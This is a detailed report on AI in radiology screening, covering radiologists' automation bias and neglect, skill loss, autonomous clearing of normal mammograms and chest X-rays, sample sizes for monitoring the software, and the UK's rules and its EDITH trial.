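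So the readers missed 29% of these cancers without the AI and 61% with it. At those rates, if an AI system missed 20% of all cancers, the share missed by both the AI and the reader would rise from about 6% to 12%.

Using the AI could still be worthwhile. At the same AI miss rate, the harm would reduce a reader's total sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points, but correct marks would offset this if they raised sensitivity by eight points on the cancers the AI finds. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of less than four points would suffice. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They also spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which makes the search more efficient when the AI marks the right place but could be harmful when the tumour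 is somewhere else.

Taib's team tracked the readers' eyes to find out why they missed more cancers. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, readers fixed their gaze about 6% less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times per second compared with 0.47), and each fixation was about 4% shorter. Such a small change in how thoroughly they searched can hardly explain all the additional misses. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

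When the AI wrongly marked normal mammograms, seeing its marks made the readers more accurate, the opposite of what automation bias would cause. Their specificity on these mammograms rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The marks came with scores, and low ones may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot when working alone, but only two did when they could see that the AI had scored its marks 10 to 35 out of 100.

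The order of the readings may also explain the result. Everyone read without the AI first, and if they were less inclined to recall women the second time, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience working with AI and that the team tested only one product.

Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false marks than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in each condition. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, but nothing prompts the expert to look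 again when a mark is missing.

### Rejecting right advice

Radiologists can also give accurate advice too little weight, which researchers call automation neglect. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment first published as a working paper in 2023. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists, most of them paid, judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's estimated probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

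The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and the researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the AI and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. Showing radiologists the AI's estimates moved their answers 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, Agarwal's team estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own judgement and to the AI's evidence. Someone who combined the two perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own judgement 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26.

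Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI then gives a result that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. If that result reflects something the radiologist has not considered, the odds should rise to one to one, or 50%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would raise the estimate only to about 30%.

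If underusing the AI had been the radiologists' only mistake, its estimates would still have helped them a little. They gained nothing on average because they also treated the AI's evidence as completely new, even though the AI had looked at the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might notice a shadow and judge it harmless. The AI then puts the chance of disease at 30% because of the same shadow. The radiologist becomes more worried, although the estimate adds little to what they had already considered. This explains why the AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure.

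The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and radiologists might give more weight to a better system. But today's systems still examine the same image as the radiologist, so greater accuracy alone would not stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

The effect of AI also varied widely between individual radiologists. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 of the radiologists performed on 15 kinds of finding. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI reduced some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by up to 1.3. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit.

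Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either, although other research had suggested they would. A simple analysis of the data showed them gaining more, but only because radiologists who happen to do badly on a set of cases usually do better on a second attempt, with or without AI. The pattern disappeared when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. The accuracy of the AI's predictions was a better guide to whether it helped than the radiologist's skill. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

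### From 30% rejected to 12%

How much radiologists rely on AI can change as they get used to it, and short experiments do not show this change. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American academic health system who read 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map of the suspicious area.

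Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in its first year of use and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. It is impossible to tell which from the study, because its only record of who had a clot was the radiologists' own reports. If they were learning, the flags they rejected in the second year should have been wrong more often than those they rejected in the first. Testing this would require an independent diagnosis for at least a sample of patients.

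The death rate barely changed after radiologists began using the AI, which is mildly reassuring. But patients with suspected clots die of many causes, so a modest rise in missed clots might not noticeably change the death rate. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others rejected almost none, so the strength of the human check on a patient's scan depended heavily on which radiologist read it.

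In American breast screening, studies of radiologists who read with AI also disagree. Ambinder's team found no significant benefit from AI for radiologists reading alone, according to AuntMinnie. But *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which 60 general radiologists using an AI workflow detected cancer at a rate similar to that of breast specialists. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane describes this study and Taib's, which appeared a week earlier, as pointing in opposite directions. The two are compatible, though, because AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses.

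### Reading first and seeing the AI afterwards

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to show the AI's marks only after the radiologist has reached a verdict. Both large European programmes did this to some extent. In MASAI, radiologists read each scan before looking at any marks the AI had made, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). In PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had judged a scan normal that the AI had flagged as suspicious.

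In PRAIM, however, radiologists could see which scans the AI had tagged "normal" before they read them. If Taib's results apply to such tags, radiologists most need to form their own opinion of these scans before seeing the tag. Triage creates a similar problem even if the software shows no marks. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when AI has sorted the scans, radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for recall because cancer is more common in some groups of scans than in others.

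Reading the scan first does not stop radiologists from changing a correct answer after they see the AI's. *Beyond autonomy* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which experts deferred to the AI even when their initial judgement had been correct. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that they trusted the AI more than themselves as to say that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they kept the rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI, and some became more confident without finding anything new in the image.

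Neither MASAI nor PRAIM compared reading first with seeing the AI's answer from the start, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Agarwal's experiment included both arrangements, but it was meant to measure how radiologists use AI, not which order works better. The team found no sign that the order of the readings affected accuracy.

One clear advantage of reading first is that it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) uses such records from seven clinical studies to examine how clinicians rely on AI. A hospital could use them to count how often the AI's answer led radiologists to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct answer, which it couldn't do from final reports alone.

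### Remedies that work against each other

Warning radiologists about an AI system's errors should make them less likely to follow bad advice, but it may also make them reject more good advice. Sossavi and colleagues tested a mild version of such a warning by telling second readers, for a random half of the cases, whether the first reader was an AI or a person. The second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they were told and 13.6% when they weren't.

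The second readers were also more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist, mainly because they rejected more of the AI's false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and final sensitivity was lower when the AI read first (85.2%) than when a radiologist did (90.7%).

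The opposite remedy is to push radiologists towards accepting the AI's advice, for example by requiring a written reason for each dismissal. This could catch some of the cancers that Warren's arbitrators dismissed, but it would also cause more false recalls. It would not help a woman whose cancer the AI had not marked. To avoid both errors, a programme has to help radiologists tell good advice from bad, which is harder than raising or lowering their overall trust in the AI.

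One way to do this is to show the AI's opinion only when it is likely to help. Agarwal's results suggest hiding uncertain predictions, since those made radiologists less accurate. Taib and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. A lower threshold produces more marks, so it is hard to meet both conditions without a more accurate system.

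Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that automation bias can decrease when users feel accountable for their own decisions. Paola Clauser, who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, thinks the most reliable solution is for each hospital to test its AI regularly on cases that represent its own patients. Radiologists' impressions are a poor substitute for such tests, because radiologists who are used to an AI system working well may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

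### Do radiologists lose the skill?

A radiologist can back up AI only if they can still read scans well without it. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which doctors who had become used to AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before they had used AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

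In radiology, the most direct evidence is a small study of lung nodules, which are spots on a CT scan that are usually harmless but can be early cancer. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked three senior radiologists to re-read, without AI, 980 scans that they had originally reported before their hospital introduced it. The radiologists re-read the scans twice, immediately after 26 months of using AI and again three months later.

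| When the radiologists read the scans | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Before they had used AI | 37.8% |
| On stopping, after 26 months with AI | 26.5% |
| After three months without AI | 43.2% |

The drop was large, but it may not mean the radiologists had become less accurate. Nobody checked which nodules were real, and most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less. The radiologists may have searched less thoroughly because they were used to the software finding tiny nodules for them, or they may have stopped mentioning nodules they considered unimportant. The reading conditions also differed, since the first reading was part of patient care, while the other two were for research and used the images alone.

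The recovery suggests a change of habit more than a lasting loss of ability. If so, the risk would be greatest in the first weeks after an AI system breaks down or a hospital switches it off. Occasional sessions without AI might preserve the habit of searching, although Wu and colleagues did not test this. Radiologists who train with AI from the beginning may be more vulnerable, because they have no earlier habit to return to. In an editorial, Clauser calls for particular care in preparing residents and for research into the risks of automation bias during their training.

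### Giving the radiologist and the AI separate jobs

Some researchers have concluded that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same task together. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University, who is also one of Agarwal's co-authors, and Eric Topol of Scripps Research proposed this in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* sets out their three models:

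- **AI first:** The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** The AI handles some cases alone and radiologists handle others alone, while the rest go to both.

Rajpurkar told RSNA that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". The editorial argues that dividing the work avoids both automation bias and automation neglect, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Agarwal's experiment supports dividing the work by case. When the team calculated the best way to assign each case, given how the radiologists had actually behaved, most cases went to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and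 few went to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer.

The same calculation suggests that many more cases would be best handled by radiologists and AI together if radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own correctly. The case for separation therefore depends on whether training or better software can correct the mistakes radiologists now make. *Beyond autonomy* argues for treating AI as a teammate rather than an autonomous doctor, but its example of experts abandoning correct judgements shows that such teamwork can go badly wrong. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* takes a middle position that separate roles may let people and software make up for each other's weaknesses if hospitals structure those roles well.

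Each model also creates new risks. When the AI handles a case alone, nobody checks for mistakes. When the AI summarises a patient's records, its summary determines which facts the radiologist sees first. In Agarwal's experiment, the clinical history was what improved the radiologists' accuracy, so a summary that leaves out an important symptom could remove the main thing they add. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol accept that AI must become much better at managing such context before hospitals use this model widely. They also call for pilot programmes and a way to certify AI systems for clinical work. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the outcome because he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which develops software that looks for many conditions in each scan, according to Radiology Today.

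Using AI as a second reader is a simpler way to keep the two readings separate, provided the radiologist does not see the AI's answer first. But arbitrators who see the AI's marks can still make the same two kinds of error.

### What a reader needs to count as oversight

Having a person look at every scan does not guarantee oversight. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024) that automation bias in human readers can "negatively impact their ability to exercise oversight". Readers can act as a check on the AI only if they have some independence from it, enough time, information the AI lacks, and the authority to overrule it.

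Independence means that radiologists record their own verdict before seeing the AI's marks, score or triage category. A screening service can test whether this works by mixing scans of known cancers that the AI missed into its readers' work, and comparing how many the readers find with and without AI. By a standard calculation, about 35 readings in each condition would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as the one Taib found, and about 350 to detect a drop of ten percentage points.

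The radiologist has to have enough time to search the whole image. Senior readers in GEMINI usually needed no more than 30 seconds to judge a spot the AI had marked, but looking for a tumour it has not marked is a different task. If a hospital uses the time AI saves to give each radiologist more scans, this search is the easiest part to cut short. Average reading times would not reveal the problem, because most scans are normal and a quick look at those gives the right answer.

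Radiologists are more likely to catch the AI's errors when they have information it lacks. In breast screening, this includes the woman's symptoms and, with systems such as Google's that don't use them, her earlier mammograms. As developers build earlier scans into their software, radiologists will lose part of that advantage. If the AI flags a pancreas that looks normal to every expert, a radiologist who has only the same scan cannot check the finding.

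Radiologists must be able to overrule the AI both when it flags a cancer and when it doesn't. A radiologist who can only dismiss the AI's flags protects patients from false alarms but cannot help a woman whose cancer the AI has missed. Radiologists must also be able to overrule the AI without a penalty. If they have to write a justification only when they disagree with it, a busy radiologist has a reason to agree. Asking for a short reason whether they agree or disagree would remove that incentive.

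## Could AI clear scans that no human reads?

AI could probably clear more than half of all screening mammograms without a human reading them, while missing few of the cancers that radiologists would have found. In two large studies, it would have missed between 13 and 55 of these cancers per 100,000 cleared scans. Radiologists who used AI on the remaining scans found more than enough extra cancers to make up for that loss. But people still read every scan in both studies, and if a screening programme left the cleared scans unread, its staff would struggle to notice if the software got worse.

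### Why a wrong "normal" is the worse error

When AI flags a healthy woman, the arbitrators or the doctors at the follow-up clinic can correct the mistake. She may worry for weeks, but the error usually does no further harm. If AI clears a woman who has cancer and nobody else reads her scan, the cancer may go unnoticed until she finds a lump or has her next mammogram, up to three years later in England. If the signs are still faint then, the same software may miss it again.

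Software that clears scans can easily look accurate, because nearly all scans are normal. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, so software that cleared scans at random would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss about 620 detectable cancers in every 100,000 scans it cleared. A real system should be judged by how far it reduces that number.

### Two strategies for the same 31,301 women

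The main trial is AITIC, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot's team ran in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. According to the abstract in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the team applied two strategies to every woman's scan. One was ordinary double reading without AI. In the other, Transpara scored the scans first. Scans with a score of 1 to 7 counted as normal without any reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts:

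| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 (63.6% fewer) |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalls with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Two radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so no woman risked having her scan go unread. This let the team count the cancers that would have been missed if AI had cleared scans alone. But they cannot compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because each woman got the benefit of both.

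The AI strategy failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recall rate. The team allowed a relative increase of up to 5%, but the rate rose by 14.8%, and the low end of the confidence interval was 9.0%. Allegretto wrongly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy passed this test.

The increase in recalls is not unreasonable given the extra cancers found. About 220 more recalls led to 30 more cancer diagnoses, or six to seven false alarms for each extra cancer. Adding a second reader in the Dutch study of double reading produced about the same ratio, which most European programmes already accept. The doubt about overdiagnosis applies here too, because the AI strategy found 35% more in-situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

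### Eleven cancers among the cleared scans

Transpara cleared 19,917 scans, and double reading found cancer in 11 of them. That is 55 per 100,000, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 99.

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares these 11 cancers with 54 that radiologists missed without AI. This makes the company's product look better than it should, because it leaves out another 13 cancers that radiologists passed as normal when they read the higher-scoring scans with the AI's support. The fair comparison is between the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed in total and the 54 missed without AI.

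Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving scans unread, because the AI strategy also helped radiologists with the scans they did read. All 54 extra cancers came from those scans. If radiologists had also read the low-scoring scans, the strategy could have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228.

Clearing the low-scoring scans therefore missed 11 cancers and saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 readings per missed cancer. At a minute each, 3,600 readings would take a radiologist 60 hours. In Aberdeen, senior readers who reviewed the AI's extra flags found roughly one cancer per hour. A service with too few radiologists would probably find more cancers by moving their time from the low-scoring scans to the flagged ones.

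Another option is to keep one reader for low-risk scans, as MASAI did. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer in 91% of the missed cases, which fits 10 of the 11. So a single reader would have caught about six on average.

Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up less than half of the cleared scans. The loss was about 98 cancers per 100,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and 19 per 100,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a hundred. The software may have been weaker on tomosynthesis, or the three-dimensional images may have let radiologists find subtle tumours that nobody would have seen on an ordinary mammogram.

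A Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations is more encouraging. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. In AITIC, the 11 cancers were 5.6% of those that double reading found. The Norwegian researchers used old scans, so they could not observe how radiologists would have read the scans that AI left for them.

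### PRAIM with the "normal" scans left unread

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the scans that the software tagged "normal", 56.7% of the total. For those scans in the AI group, they counted every cancer that radiologists had found as missed and every recall as avoided. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the real study. The recall rate, which hardly differed between the groups in the real study, would have been 15.0% lower.

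Detection hardly changed because radiologists had found so few cancers in the tagged scans. In the AI group, they had recalled 1,905 women with tagged scans, 20 of whom had cancer. Leaving those scans unread would have spared 94 women a false alarm for each cancer missed. Reading the tagged scans caused far more false alarms per cancer found than adding a second reader does.

The 20 cancers may understate how many a human reader can find, because radiologists using the AI viewer could see the tag. The software also scored the control group's scans, but the radiologists reading them did not see the result. They found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that would have carried the tag. At that rate, the radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20.

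The gap could be due to automation bias or to differences between the teams that used the viewer and those that didn't. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Estimates of what a programme would lose by giving up independent reading should use the higher rate.

| Cleared scans | Number | Cancers that radiologists found | Per 100,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, radiologists saw the tag | 154,891 | 20 | 13 |
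| PRAIM, radiologists did not see the tag | 107,164 | 25 | 23 |
| AITIC | 19,917 | 11 | 55 |

All three rates are far below the roughly 620 that clearing scans at random would miss. They are also close to a failure rate that programmes already tolerate. NHS figures on interval cancers imply that double reading misses about 20 cancers per 100,000 women that most readers would have detected. Cancers missed through AI clearing would add to these.

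The table omits cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Leaving those scans unread would not have changed the result, but some of the women would later learn that nobody had looked at their mammogram.

In September 2026, Vara, which supplied the software for PRAIM, announced the first CE certification for AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The CE mark lets a company sell a product in the European Union. The certificate is Class IIb, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes for medical devices, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

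The certified arrangement may differ from the simulated one. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* says that at least one radiologist must read each remaining scan, whereas in PRAIM two did. A programme that left the "normal" scans unread and had only one radiologist read the rest could not rely on the simulation's result. Transpara has no such certificate, so its use in AITIC was purely experimental.

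### Chest X-rays that software signs off

Software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself has been on sale for longer. The best-known product is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which the Swedish imaging company Sectra bought in April. According to Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software signs off adult chest X-rays on which it finds nothing abnormal and sends all the others to a radiologist. ChestLink's Class IIb certificate covers the European Economic Area, and it still needs approval elsewhere (Sectra, 2026).

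It is unclear how many hospitals let ChestLink send out reports that nobody has read. Sectra's announcement of the purchase mentions customers in several markets but names no hospital. Oxipit describes Leiden University Medical Centre, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, as a customer. But hospitals can also use the software in a "semi-autonomous" mode, so being a customer does not prove that Leiden sends out unread reports.

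Other places still have a radiologist read the scans. At a Singapore clinic described in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors can act at once on an X-ray that AI calls normal, but a radiologist's report follows by the next day. This gives patients a fast answer and limits how long a mistake can go unnoticed. In the United States, Aidoc received a breakthrough designation in June 2026 for software that drafts chest X-ray reports (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The designation speeds up regulatory review but does not allow the company to sell the software.

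ChestLink's measured error rate looks high as a share of the X-rays it cleared, but low as a share of the abnormal X-rays it was given. In a Danish test described by AuntMinnie, it cleared 120 of the 429 X-rays that chest specialists had judged normal. It also cleared 10 abnormal ones, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), so one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. But the study included 1,100 abnormal X-rays, and ChestLink sent 99.1% of them to a radiologist. The hospitals' original reports had identified only 72.3% of them as abnormal.

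*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a larger British study, tested a different product, Annalise, on 63,083 X-rays at five NHS hospital sites without affecting patients' care. Annalise classified 12,422 of the X-rays as normal. The study counted only clinically significant misses, and experts found 31 among those 12,422. The researchers report a miss rate of 0.05%, which divides the misses by all the X-rays. Among the X-rays that would have gone unread, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400.

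Even the rate among cleared scans can hide a poor system if disease is rare. Vasilev and colleagues list three very large studies with almost identical rates:

| Study | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among them | Per 100,000 cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 315,491 | 290 | 92 | 0.1% |
| Visa centres, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 80 | 3.8% |
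| India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 100 | 33% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but abnormal X-rays were so rare in its data that it missed about as many per 100,000 as the Moscow system did. A hospital therefore needs to know both the share of abnormal X-rays a system misses and the number it misses per 100,000 before leaving any X-rays unread.

Vasilev's team, which also ran the Moscow study, concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It proposes that two independent AI systems check each X-ray and that a radiologist read any that either system flags. The team expects this to eliminate clinically significant errors, which is too optimistic. If each system missed 1% of abnormal X-rays and their misses were unrelated, both would miss one in 10,000. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would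 miss about one in 200.

### How much time clearing would save

The case for leaving scans unread rests on the shortage of radiologists, but reading screening mammograms takes up little of their time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that it accounts for 9% of the work at Norway's breast centres, or 6.5 of 70.7 full-time positions, assuming one minute per reading.

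If AI cleared 63.6% of the scans, as in AITIC, Norway would save about 4.1 radiologist positions. A 14.8% rise in recalls would use up 0.9 of them, because a radiologist spends about an hour assessing each recalled woman. The net saving would be 3.2 positions, or less than 5% of the radiologists' total work. With PRAIM's simulated results, which include fewer recalls, the net saving would be about 4.6 positions.

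Both figures are probably too high because the cleared scans are quicker to read than the rest. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on any other. A rise in recalls could also eliminate the saving. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if Norway's recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take about 4.5 positions, more than clearing would save under AITIC's rules.

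### How many unread scans to check

Elías-Cabot's team wants programmes to introduce automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI before they leave any scans unread, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. A radiologist who sees a blurred image or a badly positioned breast can ask for another mammogram, but if no radiologist reads the scan, software has to catch these problems.

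Vara's certificate depends on a monitoring system that sets each site's operating point and tracks changes in equipment and daily performance. The system should catch a sudden shift in the scores, such as the one in London, but it cannot count the cancers in scans that the AI clears. Radiologists have to read some of the cleared scans to count those cancers soon after screening.

Suppose a programme checks whether the AI's miss rate has doubled by having two radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans and recalling any woman whose scan looks suspicious. Cancers among cleared scans are so rare that the count in a small sample depends mostly on chance. By a standard calculation, the sample has to be large enough to contain about nine missed cancers on average when the AI is working normally. The programme raises the alarm if it finds 15 or more, which would happen by chance about 4%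 of the time with an unchanged miss rate. If the rate had doubled, the sample would contain 18 on average, and the programme would detect the change about 80% of the time.

The number of scans needed is nine divided by the usual miss rate. A tenfold rise in that rate is much easier to detect, because the sample only has to be large enough to contain 0.3 missed cancers on average at the usual rate, and finding two is enough to raise the alarm.

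| Usual miss rate per 100,000 cleared scans | Scans to check for a doubling | Scans to check for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (PRAIM, tag visible) | 70,000 | 2,300 |
| 23 (PRAIM, tag not visible) | 39,000 | 1,300 |
| 55 (AITIC) | 16,000 | 540 |

The better the AI, the more scans a programme has to check to confirm that it is still good. At PRAIM's higher rate, an average Norwegian breast centre, which screens about 15,400 women a year, would need more than four years to detect a doubling, even if its radiologists read every cleared scan. Spot checks of a few hundred scans at a single clinic would be almost useless. Norway as a whole could detect a doubling in a year by checking 28% of its cleared scans. That would take about one full-time position, and about 420 women would be called back at the rate in PRAIM's control group.

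The readers would also face a dull task, with about one cancer in 4,300 scans. They might search less carefully if they knew the AI had already cleared the scans, so a programme should mix those scans into the ordinary work without a label.

Sampling more heavily from scans that scored just below the threshold would probably find more cancers for the same effort, but it could miss failures among scans with very low scores, such as the triple-negative cancer that Transpara scored 2 in the German third-reader study. A programme could also rerun the AI on a library of known cancers after every software update. This is quick and tests sensitivity directly, but it can't detect a problem with a new scanner, because the images predate it.

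A screening programme can use interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens, to look for misses among all unread scans rather than a sample. When a woman is diagnosed with one, the programme can look up whether a human read her last mammogram and, if not, ask reviewers whether the tumour was visible. The results come too late to give early warning of a decline in the AI's performance, but they can confirm one.

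The miss rate is easiest to measure while radiologists still read every scan. If Norway ran the AI for a year without showing its results to the two radiologists reading each scan, the AI would mark about 140,000 scans as clear. At PRAIM's higher rate, the radiologists would find about 33 cancers among them, enough to estimate the AI's miss rate in Norway to within about a third.

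## Who must read the scan by law, and who answers for a miss?

British rules require two people to read every NHS screening mammogram, and American rules require one. The EU's AI Act does not set a number of readers, and its rules on human oversight of medical AI will not apply before August 2028, if they ever do. When a reader misses a cancer, the radiologist or the hospital usually faces the patient's claim. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag would fare worse in court than one who had worked without AI.

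### Two human readers in the NHS

Kelly and colleagues note that the English screening programme requires two human readers, so the national guidelines and software would both have to change before a service could count AI as its second reader. The UK National Screening Committee recommends whether to make such major changes, according to the UK government's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021).

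The UK National Screening Committee turned AI down in 2021 because no AI system was as good as two expert readers and no study had shown what AI does in practice (*More work to do before we know if AI is safe*, 2021). Google's results on NHS mammograms and the MASAI trial have since weakened both reasons, although the women in MASAI attended screening more often than English women do.

Two years later, the UK National Screening Committee acknowledged in *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) that research abroad was likely to change its position. The committee still wanted a study in British screening to show how staff work with AI and what happens to the women screened.

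### What EDITH will test

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is a randomised trial meant to provide that evidence. The UK government's announcement, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, gives a figure of nearly 700,000 women. ISRCTN's registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a target of 660,000 at about 30 centres, more than six times as many women as in MASAI. It names 21 centres so far, all in England, and lists the trial as recruiting.

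Centres are randomly assigned an approved AI product and, for each clinic day, one of three methods. Women take part unless they opt out.

| Arm | Human readers | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Two | Nothing |
| AI as second reader | One | Reads after the human and looks for missed cancers |
| Triage | One if the AI score is low, two if it is high | Reads first, and the human readers can see its decision |

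Human arbitrators settle disagreements in every arm. In the triage arm, they also review every scan with a very high score. If the AI cannot process a scan, two people read it.

EDITH counts finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure it takes from MASAI, and allows at most two extra recalls per 1,000. This limit is strict because a woman whose cancer only the AI arm finds is also an extra recall, so one extra cancer per 1,000 leaves room for only one additional false alarm. MASAI's results would fit within EDITH's limit, but the AI strategy in AITIC, with about seven extra recalls per 1,000, would not.

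The test for cancer detection is less clear. The registry entry defines the null hypothesis, the claim the data must refute, as a difference of less than one cancer per 1,000. If this is meant literally, an AI system exactly as good as the one in MASAI would almost certainly fail the test. The researchers may only mean that the trial should be large enough to detect such a difference. 220,000 women per arm are enough for that, by a standard calculation that ignores the grouping by clinic day.

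The registry lists enrolment from May 2026 to November 2028. The main analysis will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers. A woman screened in late 2028 is not due again until late 2031, so a full count of the cancers that each method missed is at least five years away. The NHS could decide earlier on detection and recall rates alone, but it would be accepting fewer human readings without knowing how that affects interval cancers when women are screened every three years.

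At least one person reads every scan in EDITH, so even a clear success would not support leaving scans unread. Readers in the triage arm see the AI's decision before they make their own, which raises the problem of automation bias.

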